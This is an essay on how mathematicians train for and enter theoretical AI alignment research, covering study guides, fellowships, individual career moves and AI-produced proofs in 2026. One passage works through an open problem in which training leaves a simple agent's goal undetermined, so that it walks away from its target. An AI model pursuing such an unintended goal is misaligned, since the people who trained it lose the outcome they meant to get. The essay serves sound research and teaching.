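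The Fields Institute course is a graduate course with no formal prerequisites. Besides theory, it spends a week each on forecasting AI capabilities, how developers train language models, and attacks that get past a model's safeguards. The grade depends on a research project that should make a new contribution by the end of term. The suggested reading includes the Iliad materials, so students who find the lectures too fast can work through exercises on many of the same topics.

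Harvard's *CS 2881R*, which Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, requires much more: mathematical maturity, proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, an undergraduate course in machine learning, and enough Python to train a basic neural network. Yet it contains less theory. Most of its 13 sessions are about subjects such as jailbreaks, content policy, economic effects and military uses of AI, and students present experiments rather than proofs. For a newcomer choosing between courses, the weekly topics are a better guide than the prerequisites.

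There is also a short online course on learning theory. Gergely Szucs, who has a mathematics PhD and had worked with Kosoy for two years, taught it for six weeks in spring 2025, at about four hours a week. It covered PAC learning, VC dimension, bandits and Markov decision processes. Applicants had to attempt one easy problem and one hard one. The course assumed a mathematics student's skill with proofs but almost no advanced subject knowledge. The organisers intended it as the first part of a longer course that would reach infra-Bayesianism. They have no plans to repeat it, but the lectures, notes and homework are online.

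### Many subjects or a few?

Wentworth argues for breadth because he thinks progress on the kind of problem he works on is likely to depend on tools from other fields. If a field's own tools were enough to solve its central problem, someone would probably have solved it already. A first course introduces a subject's questions and methods, and a researcher can look up the details later. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

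A commenter on the *Study Guide* recommends studying one to three small topics in extreme depth. The commenter's example is the theory of formal grammars, which classifies languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Someone who knows this theory very well can look at the rules of a file format and estimate how easily a malicious file could take control of the program that reads it. Introductory courses rarely teach people to see such connections. The commenter also warns that always studying the broad outline creates a habit of ignoring details.

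That warning matters for anyone who wants to prove theorems. The first version of the main theorem on prover–estimator debate, for example, failed because of a detail in the definition of stability. But a beginner may not know which subject to study in depth. Soares's order, with the basics first and then a single problem, seems the best compromise for someone who already has a problem in mind.

### Is a first analysis course a waste of time?

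Wentworth calls the usual first course in analysis "mostly-useless in practice other than the proof skills". He thinks students should practise proofs elsewhere and learn the useful parts of analysis in applied courses. For example, he learned the measure theory he needed from mathematical finance. In the comments he extends this advice to introductory abstract algebra and topology, and suggests that strong students go straight to graduate courses, which usually review the background they assume.

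Kosoy, by contrast, assigns the first four chapters of Erwin Kreyszig's functional analysis textbook, which lead up to the Hahn–Banach theorem. She also assigns three chapters of Rick Durrett's graduate probability textbook, which uses measure theory throughout.

Wentworth and Kosoy disagree mostly because their research uses different mathematics. The central theorem on natural latents, which Wentworth proved with David Lorell, needs only conditional independence and entropy. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, in its general form, covers infinitely long histories and needs the Hahn–Banach theorem to handle them. A student who follows Wentworth's advice can read his theorem but not Kosoy's general theory.

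The division is less clear in recent work. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm for robust bandits relies on ellipsoids and convex optimisation, the study of problems in which any local minimum is also a global minimum. Kosoy's list has no textbook on convex optimisation, but Stephen Boyd's lectures on it are among Wentworth's strongest recommendations. Students of Kosoy's agenda could use Wentworth's guide for this topic.

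The guides also disagree about learning theory. When someone asked about it beneath the *Study Guide*, someone else replied that, as far as they knew, the field had never produced a practically useful result. This is too sweeping, but the criticism has some force for neural networks, whose success the classical guarantees can't explain. Kosoy mainly uses learning theory to define what it would mean for an agent to learn well and to prove what such an agent can achieve, so a failure to predict today's networks counts less against that use.

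The guides also disagree about linear algebra. Soares makes it optional because MIRI's work at the time was mostly about proofs and programs, and readers can follow Löb's theorem without it. Wentworth treats it as a foundation because he wants to model systems with many dimensions. He needed three textbooks and four courses, two of them on linear systems, to learn it well. For anyone interested in neural networks, Wentworth's recommendation is the better one.

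### All the fixed-point theorems

Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, has two answers for people who ask what to study for agent foundations. In *Fixed Point Exercises* (Garrabrant, 2018), he recommends the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics, because he found later classes much less helpful. He also recommends learning enough to understand all fixed-point theorems. He considers the two answers very similar.

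A fixed point of a function $f$ is an input that $f$ leaves unchanged, so that $f(x) = x$. His *Fixed Point Discussion* sorts the theorems into three families:

- **Topological.** Suppose $f$ is continuous and sends every number between 0 and 1 to another number in that range. Its graph starts on or above the line $y = x$ and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. The argument shows that a fixed point exists without finding it. Brouwer's theorem, which supplies the prices in logical induction, extends this to more dimensions.
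- **Diagonal.** Let $g$ be a program that takes another program $x$, runs $x$ on its own code, and applies $f$ to the result. Running $g$ on its own code then gives $g(g) = f(g(g))$, which is a fixed point if the program finishes. If $f$ swaps "yes" and "no", it has no fixed point, so the program can never finish with either answer. The same trick lies behind Löb's theorem.
- **Iterative.** Let $f(x) = x/2 + 1$. Starting from 0 and applying $f$ repeatedly gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the fixed point 2. Banach's theorem covers functions like this one, which bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. It also explains why repeated use of the Bellman equation converges to the right values.

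Garrabrant divides pure mathematics into algebra, analysis, topology, logic and combinatorics, and finds a key fixed-point theorem in each, so someone who learns these theorems has sampled all five fields. His sequence *Fixed Points* has about 30 exercises for this purpose, most of which don't go much deeper than a first course.

This is good advice for the problems Garrabrant studies, which often involve an agent reasoning about itself or about others who are reasoning about it. It is less useful in areas that need mathematics a student wouldn't learn from fixed-point theorems, such as the resolution of singularities behind singular learning theory and the concentration inequalities used to show how many features fit in a layer.

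Garrabrant's advice on breadth resembles Wentworth's, but they recommend different courses. Garrabrant's first courses include topology and analysis, which Wentworth would skip in favour of mechanics, economics and biology. Wentworth distrusts very general mathematics unless it helps to model something, whereas Garrabrant sees an idea's recurrence across so many fields as a reason to study it.

### What has gone out of date

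Soares's guide is the most dated, even in its own subject. It says that no formal theory yet exists for reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, and lists papers that predate logical induction. It calls corrigibility so new that a paper or two is enough to catch up, and omits the later theorems on incomplete preferences and on several rewards ranked in strict priority. According to the notes at the top, the guide has had only light updates since 2015, and newcomers should start with other introductions. MIRI has since parted with its agent foundations team, so the job the guide prepared people for has largely disappeared. The sections on logic and computability are much less dated, because the theorems in the textbooks haven't changed.

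Deep learning is the largest omission in the older guides. Soares recommends an introductory machine learning course and a theory textbook, but nothing on why large networks generalise or what they compute internally. Kosoy's list includes the foundations and the online learning chapter from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, but omits the preceding chapter on neural networks. Watanabe's book on singular learning theory appears only as bonus reading. These choices make sense for a theory of ideal agents, but they would leave a student unprepared for most current work on neural networks.

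Wentworth asks theorists to study machine learning and build systems from scratch, and suggests an older course in which students work out gradients by hand. This is a sound way to learn how training works, but his guide predates much of the research on superposition and sparse autoencoders, and it doesn't cover the theory of wide networks or singular learning theory.

Wentworth's guide has other gaps, some of which he has acknowledged. When a commenter noticed that it left out algorithmic information theory, which covers Kolmogorov complexity, he replied that he had read the standard textbook and forgotten to list it. Another commenter said the guide lacked random processes, cryptography and a serious course in logic. Wentworth agreed about cryptography, but thought that in logic the concepts matter more than careful proofs. That may be true for his research, but knowing the concepts would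 not be enough for Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, where the result depends on the length of each proof.

The Iliad materials fill most of the gap on deep learning, with separate days on its unexplained successes, training dynamics, singular learning theory, interpretability, the influence of individual training examples, and practical engineering. But they have no module on infra-Bayesianism, category theory or proof assistants, and a day is too short to prepare anyone to extend a theory. The organisers describe the opening days on learning theory as a lightning tour. Someone who finds a promising topic there will next need a specialised list, such as Kosoy's or, for singular learning theory, the Timaeus guide.

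### Does following a guide lead to research?

No published study shows that following a guide helps. The evidence is mostly individual histories, and the most encouraging is Alex Turner's. In *Becoming Stronger*, written under the name TurnTrout, he reviewed the books he read while working through MIRI's guide, starting in 2018. They included *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a standard AI textbook and Terence Tao's *Analysis I*, the kind of book Wentworth would skip. In 2019 he and his colleagues produced the first version of their theorems on power-seeking, which combine Markov decision processes with linear algebra. The reading very likely helped, but Turner was already a graduate student, so he might have learned the same material anyway.

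Soares is a second case. In *On learning difficult things*, he describes his first ten weeks of teaching himself from an earlier MIRI course list. He later co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility and the guide itself. But people who succeed are more likely to leave such records than people who give up. A partial counterexample is a researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 and later said he had read practically none of the guide's books.

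Other reports describe learning rather than research. A commenter on *Fixed Point Exercises* asked how long a decent programmer with basic algebra and statistics would need, at two hours a day, to understand a technical MIRI paper. A reader replied that they had been in a similar position at the start of the year and could now work through *Logical Induction*. A reader of Wentworth's guide returned after four years, having studied much of what it recommends, and said the tools were very useful for modelling the world, but that it remained to be seen whether they would help to improve the world. Participants in the April 2026 Iliad course mostly recommended it, though some found the teaching uneven. It is too soon to know what research they will do.

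RAISE, a volunteer project that later paid its staff, made the only attempt at a proper test. In 2018 it took over an online course that two other people had built and abandoned in 2015. *Soon a weekly AI Safety prerequisites module on LessWrong* (2018) set out the aim of teaching 80% of the relevant concepts in a bachelor's degree using 20% of the material. When a reader asked why machine learning was missing, one of the course's creators explained that his background was purely in the foundations of mathematics. In February 2019, RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* still covered mostly set theory, computability and logic, with machine learning planned for later.

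RAISE tested the course that April and found no positive result. *Our plan for 2019-2020* attributes this to the trial's design, which had few participants and didn't measure what they knew beforehand, so the result doesn't show that the course taught nothing. Even a better trial would have measured knowledge of the prerequisites, not whether anyone could use that knowledge in research.

RAISE closed in June 2019 after two funders turned it down. One critic, replying to *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* (Leong, 2019), doubted that RAISE's makers had either experience of alignment research or the technical background they were trying to teach. In a note added to *RAISE post-mortem* in 2021, the founder gave a more practical explanation, which was that RAISE had spent about two years writing its own readings, while a newer course from Cambridge looked likely to succeed because it used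 existing ones.

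## How much mathematical maturity is needed, and how do mathematicians enter the field?

The programmes that train and pay newcomers often select for something less specific than the subjects listed in the study guides. Dovetail (2026), a small research group in agent foundations, advertised fellowships in graduate-level mathematics without requiring any particular field. It explained that it wanted mathematical maturity above all, because nobody is an expert in agent foundations. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), which opened applications for courses and fellowships in the second half of the year, gives "estimated mathematical strength" as the basis for admission.

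The argument for selecting for mathematical maturity is that people can learn a new subject faster than they can learn to do mathematics. Dovetail has found that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to its research problems, whereas learning to write reliable proofs usually takes years. Critics reply that good judgement about what to work on is scarcer than mathematical skill, and that the most important problems are not yet mathematical. A vague requirement may also put off capable people who can't tell whether they meet it.

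### How strict are the requirements in practice?

Iliad looks mainly for mathematical expertise, which it says typically comes from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It chose 16 people from 40 applicants for the first Iliad Intensive, in April 2026. One enquirer had no mathematics degree but had taken courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser replied that they would probably have got into the April cohort, though the standard might change. The organiser told another enquirer, a student with no research experience whose most impressive technical achievement was having "read some books", to list those books.

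Dovetail accepts people from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, but they must be ready to begin research at graduate level. It says the undergraduates it has met at this level had all gone beyond what their degrees taught. After two interviews, it pays applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours developing a research proposal, which tests research ability more directly than a degree does. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) describes a more selective programme, for researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields with a PhD, a postdoctoral position or equivalent experience.

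| Programme | Length | Intended applicants | Pay or allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 4 weeks | Usually people with a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science | $5,000 |
| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | 3 months | People with strong mathematics | $6,000 a month for travel and housing |
| PIBBSS × Iliad residency | 6 weeks | PhD or postdoctoral level, or equivalent | $6,000–$15,000 |
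| Dovetail fellowship, summer 2026 | 10 weeks | Undergraduate to postdoctoral level, living in the UK | £30 an hour, or about £12,000 full time |

The April figures suggest that the entry requirement for a taught course was lower than its wording implied, though it may have risen since. When Iliad (2026) added three more fellowship cohorts later in the year, it cited the number and quality of its applicants and its expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon.

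Admission figures include only people who applied. Braun's complaint that "mathematical maturity" is vague matters more in admissions than in a classroom, because people who misjudge the requirement may never apply. Both people who wrote to Iliad were unsure whether they were good enough, and the organiser encouraged both. Others are excluded regardless of ability, because Dovetail's funding restricted it to UK residents and Iliad can't provide visas.

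It is too early to tell whether these programmes choose the right people. Dovetail's fellowship had to end by mid-August 2026, and Iliad's autumn fellowship finished only on 4 December. Dovetail also warns that big results usually take longer than ten weeks. Even a successful cohort would be weak evidence that mathematical strength was the reason, because a programme that admits only strong mathematicians has nobody to compare them with. A fair test would be to also admit some people with weaker mathematics and better knowledge of AI, then compare the two groups' research a few years later.

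### Is good judgement scarcer?

The strongest doubts about recruiting for mathematical ability come from *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion that an academic mathematician started. One commenter argued that the world has far more technical ability than strategic competence, and that average strategic judgement in the field falls as it grows because the people with the best judgement saw the risk from AI early and joined first. Another commenter objected that a few people with good judgement can direct many who have only technical skill. The first doubted that even the early researchers had enough judgement, because they took until late 2025 to write down some strategic points that seem obvious in hindsight.

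alkjash, a mathematician writing to persuade colleagues to enter the field, takes nearly the opposite view. Acting with imagination outside mathematics requires practice, in this account, but is easy compared with algebraic geometry, and many leading AI researchers have deep mathematical backgrounds. (The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay because AI had helped to write it.) The backgrounds of successful researchers don't settle the question. They show that mathematics and judgement can go together, but they leave out the mathematicians who entered the field and chose badly.

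Dovetail acknowledges that many of its ideas are still "pre-mathematical", so a fellow may first have to translate an idea into a suitable formalism. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, also acknowledges that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. For example, functional decision theory needs logical counterfactuals, but a commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that the objects they describe don't exist, so even listing the properties they should have requires philosophical progress.

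This is a good objection to selecting for speed at solving stated problems, but it has less force against mathematical maturity in the broader sense. Someone proposing a definition of logical counterfactuals would have to test it on cases like the program that takes \$5 instead of \$10, and notice when it permits a spurious proof. A good definition can also open up a subject. The Alignment Project, UK AISI's research fund, hopes that formalising intuitive ideas about AI security will make hard problems approachable, as the concept of entropy did for information theory.

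A researcher can be mathematically mature and still not know whether solving a problem would make anyone safer. A commenter who enjoys mathematics thought it was probably good training for alignment research, but advised against spending most of one's training time on it. That advice seems too strong for someone who wants to prove theorems about agents or debate, but it is more reasonable for someone who hasn't yet decided which problems matter.

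### What mathematicians have, and what they must learn

Research mathematicians are used to being stuck. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, learned to do research. At Princeton he spent eight months reading theory, growing more anxious until he begged his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for a problem. After he solved it, Sarnak kept giving him harder problems, most of which he failed to solve, so that he would learn what made them hard. Tsimerman later built his career partly on applying tools from one area of mathematics to another where nobody was using them. Experience with being stuck and the habit of borrowing tools from other areas should both help in theoretical alignment research, which has few established methods.

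What many mathematicians lack is practice in choosing problems by their usefulness. Levine, whose survey sorts open problems in AI safety by mathematical field, illustrates this with an imaginary AI tool for proving inequalities. The developers ask it to produce a proof that a computer can check, or else answer "unknown". They score it on a benchmark, train it on sample proofs, test it on new inequalities and release it. Mathematicians then find several faults:

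| What goes wrong | Where the mistake was |
|---|---|
| The tool proves a weaker statement than the user meant | The definition of the task |
| It scores well on short routine problems but can't prove the lemma a user needs | The choice of benchmark |
| It fails on cases such as zero denominators | The training examples |
| It passed the test only because the test problems resembled the training ones | The design of the test |

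Each fault leads to a different kind of mathematics, such as formal specification or the design of scoring rules. A mathematician who starts with the finished benchmark will miss the first two faults, even if the resulting theorem is good.

Mathematicians entering the field also often lack experience with machine learning. alkjash thinks this matters less now, because language models can handle the matrix calculations while people choose the right questions. That is true of much routine coding, but the standard sampler for the local learning coefficient can return plausible, wrong numbers, and a researcher who has never trained a network is less likely to notice. Inexperience matters little at first in purely mathematical groups such as Dovetail, whose research involves no machine learning as such.

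A first pass through the field takes weeks. The April Iliad Intensive offered about 6.5 hours of learning a day, five days a week, for four weeks, or about 130 hours in all. Levine recommends a course called ARENA for the engineering side. For a first research project, he suggests MATS or SPAR, which pair newcomers with mentors.

Mathematicians can also begin without leaving their jobs. alkjash advises starting a reading course in one's own department, since many doctoral students and postdocs are already worried about AI and their careers. Contacting the university's AI safety group is another easy step, because such groups do relatively little with mathematics departments. alkjash also expects that philanthropists may soon be an easier source of money for mathematical safety research than the US National Science Foundation, though this depends partly on AI companies' stock market listings.

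### Four ways in

Tsimerman's route is the most prominent. He won the Fields Medal for work in number theory and algebraic geometry, including his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, and announced at a press conference afterwards that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. He had been interested in AI risk since at least 2025, when he co-wrote a classification of scenarios in which AI leads to the death of most or all of humanity. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto, but Cohen's *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026) described the move as a leave of absence.

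In September, Tsimerman announced that he was also a co-founder and the scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI is not affiliated with any company or larger institution. It will run seminars and working groups like a university department, and publish lecture notes or blog posts when peer review would be too slow. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027. Tsimerman wants to learn how to extract what a network has learned from its "pile of numbers", and he says mathematicians are comfortable working on problems for which nobody yet has the right ideas. In November, in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argued to a general audience that mathematics is a way to understand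 a technology's foundations precisely and reproducibly.

Levine has contributed mainly by collecting and stating problems. Mathematicians know him for work on chip-firing, in which piles of chips on a network spill over to their neighbours. To write his survey, he had the AI model Claude Opus 4 read about 100 safety papers and summarise their results and techniques. He supplied the structure and wrote parts of the introduction. The model drafted the sections, which he then edited heavily. He calls this kind of work civic mathematics, meaning that a mathematician asks which theorems, out of all those one could prove, would do the most good.

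The mathematician who started the forum discussion has not changed jobs or research fields, but talks to colleagues about the risk from AI and reports persuading about 20 of them that the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5%. Those conversations relied on personal trust, and the mathematician was unsure how to reach people they hardly knew.

A postdoctoral researcher in mathematical physics described a less smooth transition in the same discussion. When the researcher looked for theoretical work, Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because too many people had applied and the managers were giving their time to less developed teams. The researcher responded by compiling a survey of organisations where theorists might fit. This experience suggests that recruiting more mathematicians won't help a subfield much if nobody has time to assess and supervise them, though one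 person's experience can't establish a general shortage of places.

These cases don't show how much mathematics a person needs, because all four people were already trained researchers. Tsimerman's reputation also gave him choices that most newcomers won't have.

### Can anyone package the problems for outsiders?

Levine's survey arranges its eight main open problems so that a logician or a geometer can turn straight to their own subject. His Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository gives the full context and accepts solutions, corrections and new problems. Researchers at MIRI tried something similar around 2012–14, when they described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming one.

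Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, thinks this can't work for the parts that matter. In the forum discussion, he argued that progress requires people to spend years on a large, unresolved question and stay willing to revise their basic concepts. He doubts that anyone can point others at such a question. He also thinks that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past 20 years wouldn't come close to a solution, and he would rather scientists worked on increasing human intelligence.

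Another commenter found many of the problems either badly defined or intractable. Programs vary so much that general claims about them are hard to prove, yet agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the start. A working mathematician agreed.

Levine's problem MAIS-08, a one-dimensional version of the coin game, shows what packaging can preserve and what it loses. Suppose the coin is always at least one step to the agent's right during training, and the agent receives the coin's relative position $d$ and a constant $k$. A linear policy multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and moves right if the total is positive.

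Gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for two-way choices, turns the weights towards the direction that separates the training examples by the widest margin. The hardest example is a coin one step away, with input $(1,k)$, so the weights end up proportional to $(1,k)$ whatever their starting values. The total is then proportional to

$$d + k^2.$$

When the coin is one step to the left, $d=-1$. If $k=1/2$, the total is $-0.75$ and the agent goes to the coin. If $k=2$, the total is $3$ and it walks away. The agent's apparent goal therefore depends on the programmer's arbitrary choice of $k$.

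This argument no longer works with two layers. That case is open, and a mathematician can work on it without knowing anything about language models. The reduced problem keeps an important feature of the original: training can leave a goal undetermined, and a seemingly harmless design choice can then decide it. But nobody knows what corresponds to $d$ and $k$ inside a language model, and solving MAIS-08 wouldn't reveal it.

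Packaging has worked best where the definitions were already precise. For example, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun could repair the main theorem on prover–estimator debate because it was an ordinary statement in complexity theory. Any package on logical counterfactuals would have to include a definition, and finding one is the hard part. Benson-Tilsen's objection therefore seems right for some of agent foundations but too pessimistic for the rest of the field.

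### Should newcomers join the large laboratories?

The forum discussion was meant more to keep mathematicians out of AI companies than to recruit alignment researchers. Many mathematicians were considering jobs at these companies, some without having thought about catastrophic risk "for five minutes". Persuading them not to go seemed much easier than finding them useful safety research. The worry is that speeding up dangerous technology is easier than making it safe. As a possible example, alkjash cites mathematicians' work with leading laboratories on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, which probably helped make current models so strong at mathematics.

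Tsimerman thinks a machine learning laboratory is the best place for him to work on safety. He joined one but still favours outside limits, and he welcomed an open letter in which AI company employees called for US infrastructure that could pause or slow development. His later decision to help found an independent institute suggests he doesn't think all the work should happen inside companies. Be Giant doesn't say whether he kept his position at OpenAI.

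A commenter also noted that the answer depends on what someone thinks the main danger is. Helping a careful company makes more sense if the main danger is people misusing the technology than if it is the technology itself.

Access to the most powerful models is a weaker reason for a theorist to join a company than for an experimenter. Nobody needs an unreleased model to work on bounded proof search, the sensitivity of an argument in debate, or any of Levine's eight problems. Someone who wants to study how a company's own systems behave has a stronger reason to join. The job matters too, since a mathematician hired to improve a model's reasoning will mostly advance its capabilities. Others in the discussion suggested ARC, Resolution, Kosoy's agenda and ARIA's programme as alternatives, but a place may not be available, as the postdoc found.

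### What is the training worth when AI can prove theorems?

In July 2026 Tsimerman predicted that AI would surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had already stopped taking graduate students, because a conventional project might prepare them for a career that no longer exists. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September one of the company's internal models had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost for the October release of manuscripts at $100 to $1,000 per result.

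A newcomer's ability to prove a precisely stated result is worth much less than it was a year ago. People are left to decide what to prove, check the formal statement, and understand the answer well enough to use it.

People may not remain the only ones who choose problems. alkjash expects research taste to be the main thing mathematicians can still offer, but *Math after AI*, an essay from August 2026, warns that anyone who expects AI to be unable to pose problems or build theories will be disappointed. Levine's repository supports the warning. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems one night while Levine slept. He then had GPT 5.6 Sol check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and the ones that passed became the repository's first list.

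AI has also made mathematical ability harder to judge. *Math after AI* observes that mathematicians prize solutions to open problems partly because they are the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, says publication used to announce a result, identify the people behind it, and show that they understood it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not do all three. About 10,000 software agents produced it in 88 hours, and when Gamburd wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read all 166 pages.

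Theoretical computer scientists had to respond quickly to AI-written papers. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, August 2026) reported that papers written almost entirely by AI were increasingly as good as those at major conferences. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, found that authors could now make progress on important problems without understanding them or why they matter. For the 2027 meeting, it limited each author to five submissions, made the papers public, and required authors to give their names and provide a video in which one of them explains the work.

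STOC asks for a 20 to 30 minute video covering the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. An author must appear on screen, and the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

This is good evidence that people increasingly have to demonstrate their understanding separately, but the test is weak. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, and they still judge mainly the paper. The committee worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but nobody has to answer questions in a recording. Authors may use AI to organise the talk, so someone could rehearse an explanation they only half understand. The five-paper limit didn't keep numbers down either. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. The call for papers (STOC,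 2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the decision date, so the effect on which papers get in is still unknown.

Alignment programmes have the same difficulty. An AI could write much of a research proposal or an essay about a difficult mathematical concept. Applicants would find it harder to fake a live conversation in which they have to change a definition or say which step of a proof would then fail. Dovetail's two interviews are better suited to this kind of questioning than its written proposal.

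All eight of Levine's own problems were still open when he finished the survey in mid-September 2026, before OpenAI's October release. AI had already helped with one of them, MAIS-01, where Sol proposed a repair for the gap it had found in Critch's proof. Anyone choosing a MAIS problem should first check the verdicts in the AI Safety Formalization Atlas. It then makes sense to give the problem to a current AI model before spending months on it. If the model produces a proof, the newcomer can still learn a lot by finding out whether the proof answers Levine's question, which assumptions it needs, and whether the result holds in a less simplified case.
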